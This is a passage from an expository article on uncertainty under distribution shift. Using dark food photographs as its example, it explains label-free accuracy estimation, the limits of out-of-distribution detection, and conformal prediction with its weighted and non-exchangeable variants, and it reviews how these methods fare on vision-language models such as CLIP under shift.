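Ranking has the same problem, because every answer that is right in world A is wrong in world B and vice versa. An AUROC of 0.8 in A therefore becomes 0.2 in B. More labelled photographs of the old kind would not help, because they would be the same in both worlds.

The model's confidence may still be accurate in the real world, but these data cannot prove it. A system that defers every dark photograph also avoids errors in both worlds. Any more useful guarantee requires an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

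### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general condition for determining a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without their labels. Even if we know exactly how the old inputs and labels are distributed, and how often each new input occurs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if this knowledge, plus any assumptions about the change, leaves only one possible $P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input.

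Two common assumptions limit how the data can change. Under covariate shift, the chance of each label given the input stays the same, and every new input could also have occurred in the old data. Under label shift, the frequency of each label can change, but the inputs with a given label are distributed as before. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the same data.

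In an invented example, half of the old photographs show soup and half show cake. Soup looks brown in 90% of its photographs and cake in 40%. A classifier that calls brown pictures soup and all others cake is right 75% of the time. In the new photographs, 80% are brown, and without labels we can't tell which of two changes caused this. If the restaurant now serves more soup (label shift), soup must make up 80% of the dishes, and accuracy rises to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$. If someone instead picked more brown pictures from the old collection (covariate shift), accuracy falls to 73%.

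In practice, estimates can still be good. Garg and colleagues propose using old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate on that data. The share of new answers below the same threshold is then the estimated new error rate. In tests that included artificially corrupted photographs, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method would fail if a model's accuracy collapsed in the dark while its confidence stayed the same, and the theorem implies that every such method fails on some shifts.

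Severe darkness is a difficult case even under the covariate-shift assumption. If the old photographs were all well lit, the dark ones violate the requirement that every new input could have occurred before.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

One might try to detect the unfamiliar photographs and defer those. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn this detection from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if, for every allowed pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data, the algorithm's performance approaches the best that its class of models can achieve as the training data grow.

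If every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed, only trivial model classes can learn to tell the two apart. One reason is that the same picture may be familiar under one pairing and unfamiliar under another.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. The theorem for ranking inputs by familiarity measures a model class's capacity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It assumes that, for each input, the class contains some ranking that puts that input last. The task is then not learnable once the number of possible inputs is at least

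$$(28d + 14)\log(14d + 7)$$

For $d$ equal to one million, this is about 460 million inputs. Colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels already number about $10^{7398}$.

The positive results require restrictions on which inputs can appear. For example, if there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, classification with detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single rule be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data allowed with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a universal detector, though detection can succeed when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style.

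The strict definition of learnability requires one rate of improvement to hold for every pairing. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. An engineer who does not know which case applies may therefore not know how much data is enough.

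### Damage that someone foresaw

The two-worlds argument depends on the labelled data being the same in both worlds. If an engineer expects dark photographs, they can use software to darken labelled ones, and the labels remain correct. If the model's accuracy on those darkened photographs differed between the two worlds, the labelled data would now differ too.

The engineer can then fit a correction that also depends on darkness. One simple form is

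$$\log \frac{c'}{1-c'} = a + b \log \frac{c}{1-c} + g\,s$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, $c'$ is the corrected value, $s$ is the darkness in stops, and $a$, $b$ and $g$ are numbers to fit. Measuring an image's brightness requires no labels, so the correction can run on new photographs.

The labelled photographs have to include severities between clean and the most degraded. In Ferdous's first study, Qwen2-VL stated about 90% confidence on clean photographs and was right on 99%. At about 6 stops, it stated 87% and was right on 22%. Fitting $a$ and $g$ to these two conditions, with $b$ set to 1, gives a corrected confidence of 70–75% at 3.8 stops. This is too low, because the model's accuracy was still 92% there and fell suddenly between 3.8 and about 6 stops.

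The simulated damage also has to match the real damage. A correction fitted to the darkest condition of the first study would have given about 22% confidence. The same model scored 60% in the repeat at the same nominal darkness, so that confidence would have been about 38 points too low.

Severe darkness is a shift that can be only partly foreseen. It is easy to predict that some photographs will be dark, but harder to predict the sensor noise, the camera's processing, or which dishes people photograph at night.

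### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee by returning a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. It requires labelled calibration examples and a score for how badly an answer fits an input. A simple choice is $s(x, y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$. With $\alpha$ as the acceptable share of misses, the procedure is:

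1. Compute the score of the right answer for each of $n$ calibration photographs.
2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new photograph, return every option with a score of at most $\hat{q}$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration photographs and the target coverage is 90%. Then $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If the three largest scores are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.75, so the set contains every option with a probability of at least 25%. For a photograph with probabilities of 60% for pizza, 30% for quiche, 6% for ramen and 4% for pho, the set is pizza and quiche.

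If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It is among the 18 smallest with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the returned set. The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It does not require a well-calibrated model, although a poor model will usually get larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration photographs, $k$ is larger than $n$, and only the set of all options has guaranteed coverage of 90%.

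Now suppose the new photographs are much darker than the calibration ones. The model gives one dish 85% and the other three 5% each, and its top choice is right 22% of the time. With the old threshold, every set contains only that dish, so coverage is 22% instead of 90%. A model that gave each dish 25% would have returned all four, and every set would have included the correct one. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't protect against overconfidence that appears only after calibration.

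Calibrating on equally dark photographs would restore the coverage. The right answer's score would be 0.15 on 22% of them and 0.95 on the other 78%, so with enough photographs the threshold would be 0.95, and every set would contain all four dishes. These sets wouldn't identify the dish, but they would correctly lead the system to defer.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Suppose 10% of the photographs are dark in both the calibration set and the test set. The data are exchangeable, but coverage could still be 98% on the clean photographs and 18% on the dark ones, which averages to 90%. An engineer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each range of brightness, which requires at least nine labelled photographs in each range for 90% coverage.

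### Reweighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the guarantee to covariate shift. Each calibration example gets a weight that reflects how much more common such inputs have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

The threshold for a new input $x$ is then a weighted quantile. Calibration score $i$ has a share $w(X_i) / \big(\sum_j w(X_j) + w(x)\big)$ of the total weight. The new input has the remaining share, which the method assigns to a score of infinity because its right answer is unknown. If that share exceeds $\alpha$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option.

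They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. The target coverage was 90%. Average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% when they changed the mix of test inputs. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from test inputs raised it to 91.0%.

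Weighting relies more heavily on fewer examples. If $w_i$ is the weight of calibration example $i$, a common approximation for how many examples remain useful is the effective sample size,

$$\hat{n} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

In a hypothetical example, a calibration set has 1,000 photographs, some dark and the rest bright, and 80% of the new photographs are dark. The table shows what happens as dark photographs become rarer in the calibration set, with a target of 90%.

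| Dark photographs out of 1,000 | Weight of each dark photograph | Effective sample size | New dark photograph's share of the weight | Valid set for a new dark photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 735 | 0.2% | Depends on the scores |
| 100 | 8 | 155 | 0.8% | Depends on the scores |
| 10 | 80 | 16 | 7.4% | Depends on the scores |
| 5 | 160 | 7.8 | 13.8% | Every option |
| 1 | 800 | 1.6 | 44.4% | Every option |
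| 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No guarantee from weighting |

With 10 dark photographs, the threshold for a new dark one is at least the highest of their 10 scores. With 7 or fewer, the new photograph's share of the weight exceeds 10% and the method has to return every option. With none, the weights cannot describe the shift. *KMM-CP* (2026) likewise requires that test inputs not fall where the calibration distribution has zero probability.

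Real photographs also differ in far more ways than brightness, which makes the weights hard to estimate. Even in the wing-section test, with only five input variables, one kind of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the test set. That implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap the classifier's probabilities.

### A bound that needs no model of the change

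Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage any change can cost. Let $Z$ be the sequence of calibration examples followed by the test example, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with calibration example $i$ and the test example swapped. With weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

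Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Ordinary conformal prediction sets all the weights to 1. If the examples are independent and each calibration example's distribution is at distance $d$ from the test distribution, coverage falls below the target by at most $2d - d^2$. With a target of 90%, guaranteed coverage is about 86% for $d = 0.02$, 71% for $d = 0.1$ and 15% for $d = 0.5$. Above $d \approx 0.68$ the bound guarantees no coverage, and the distance between clean and severely dark photographs is probably much larger.

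A stronger version of the bound compares the scores instead of the photographs, so changes that do not affect the scores do not lower the bound. If a model were equally accurate and confident on slightly dim pictures, the bound could stay close to 90%. But computing the scores on new photographs requires their correct labels, so an engineer without them cannot measure the distance.

Giving less relevant examples lower weights can help when conditions change gradually. A camera system at dusk could give the most weight to labelled photographs from the last few minutes. In a test on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues used weighting to keep coverage near 90%, while coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that for a substantial period. Setting all the weights to zero reduces the possible loss of coverage to zero, but the answer set then contains every possible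 answer.

### Guarantees for language and vision-language models

Conformal prediction still depends on these assumptions when used with a larger model. For example, *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers the usual guarantee if the data are exchangeable. The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind, but not a sudden change in lighting.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the weighted method to text. They represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then get the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from unlabelled new ones. Under a large shift, a new prompt can have such a high weight that the prediction set contains every answer, so they replace its weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, they report more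 reliable coverage than with standard conformal prediction, especially under substantial shifts.

Replacing the weight makes the sets smaller, but it can also hide a lack of overlap. If none of the calibration prompts resembles the new ones and they all have the same tiny weight, the new prompt gets that weight too. All the shares are then equal, so the method gives the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction, and coverage can fail as it did for the dark photographs.

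*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that new data are a different mixture of known kinds. For example, a system calibrated on day and night photographs might receive a larger share of night ones. A new kind of damage would violate this assumption. The guarantees also require a classifier whose estimates of an input's kind are reliable across many groups of inputs. On synthetic data, the paper's method improved coverage where the standard method fell short. On a language task, both methods roughly met the coverage target on average, but the new method's coverage varied less.

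The most detailed results come from Sharma and Dutta (2026), who tested three image–caption matching models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* They set thresholds for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then used them on other images, including sketches of the same 1,000 categories.

Average coverage on sketches was about 86% for all three models, partly because the scoring method adds options in order of probability until their total is high enough, so sets grow when the probability is spread over more options. CLIP's average set grew from 11.5 categories on photographs to 26.7 on sketches. Sets built from each option's own probability alone, as in the dish example, covered 77–84% of sketches. On photographs selected to be hard for image classifiers, this simpler method covered 29–45%, compared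 with 65–82% for the cumulative method.

Some categories also had much lower coverage than the average. On sketches, coverage was below 70% for 10–12% of the categories and zero for the worst. With 50 sketches per category, a predictor with true coverage of 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance. The table shows how well several repairs worked for CLIP on sketches.

| Method | Information about the sketches | Average coverage | Coverage of worst category | Average set size |
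|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate threshold for each category, set on photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Thresholds for groups of similar categories | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores of calibration images and sketches | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate threshold for each category, set on sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

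Sharma and Dutta found that only labelled sketches improved coverage of the worst category, and even 15 per category, or 15,000 in all, raised it only to about 53%. Measurements on ordinary photographs barely predicted which categories would fail, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19. When the coverage target was raised to 99.9%, coverage of CLIP's worst category was still only 31%, even though each prediction set contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 categories.

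Another option is to defer whenever a set is large. Answering only when the set had five categories or fewer, CLIP answered 47% of the sketches, with 88% coverage and an average set size of 2.3. This needs no labelled sketches, but it has no guarantee, because the model's own output determines which sketches remain.

Average coverage was higher when the calibration images were harder than the test images. Thresholds set on sketches gave about 93% coverage on ordinary photographs, whereas thresholds set on photographs gave 86% on sketches. Sharma and Dutta caution that this held for the datasets they tested and is not a general rule. To prepare a system for low light, an engineer could similarly calibrate on photographs darker than those the system is likely to receive, and accept larger answer sets on the brighter photographs it does receive.
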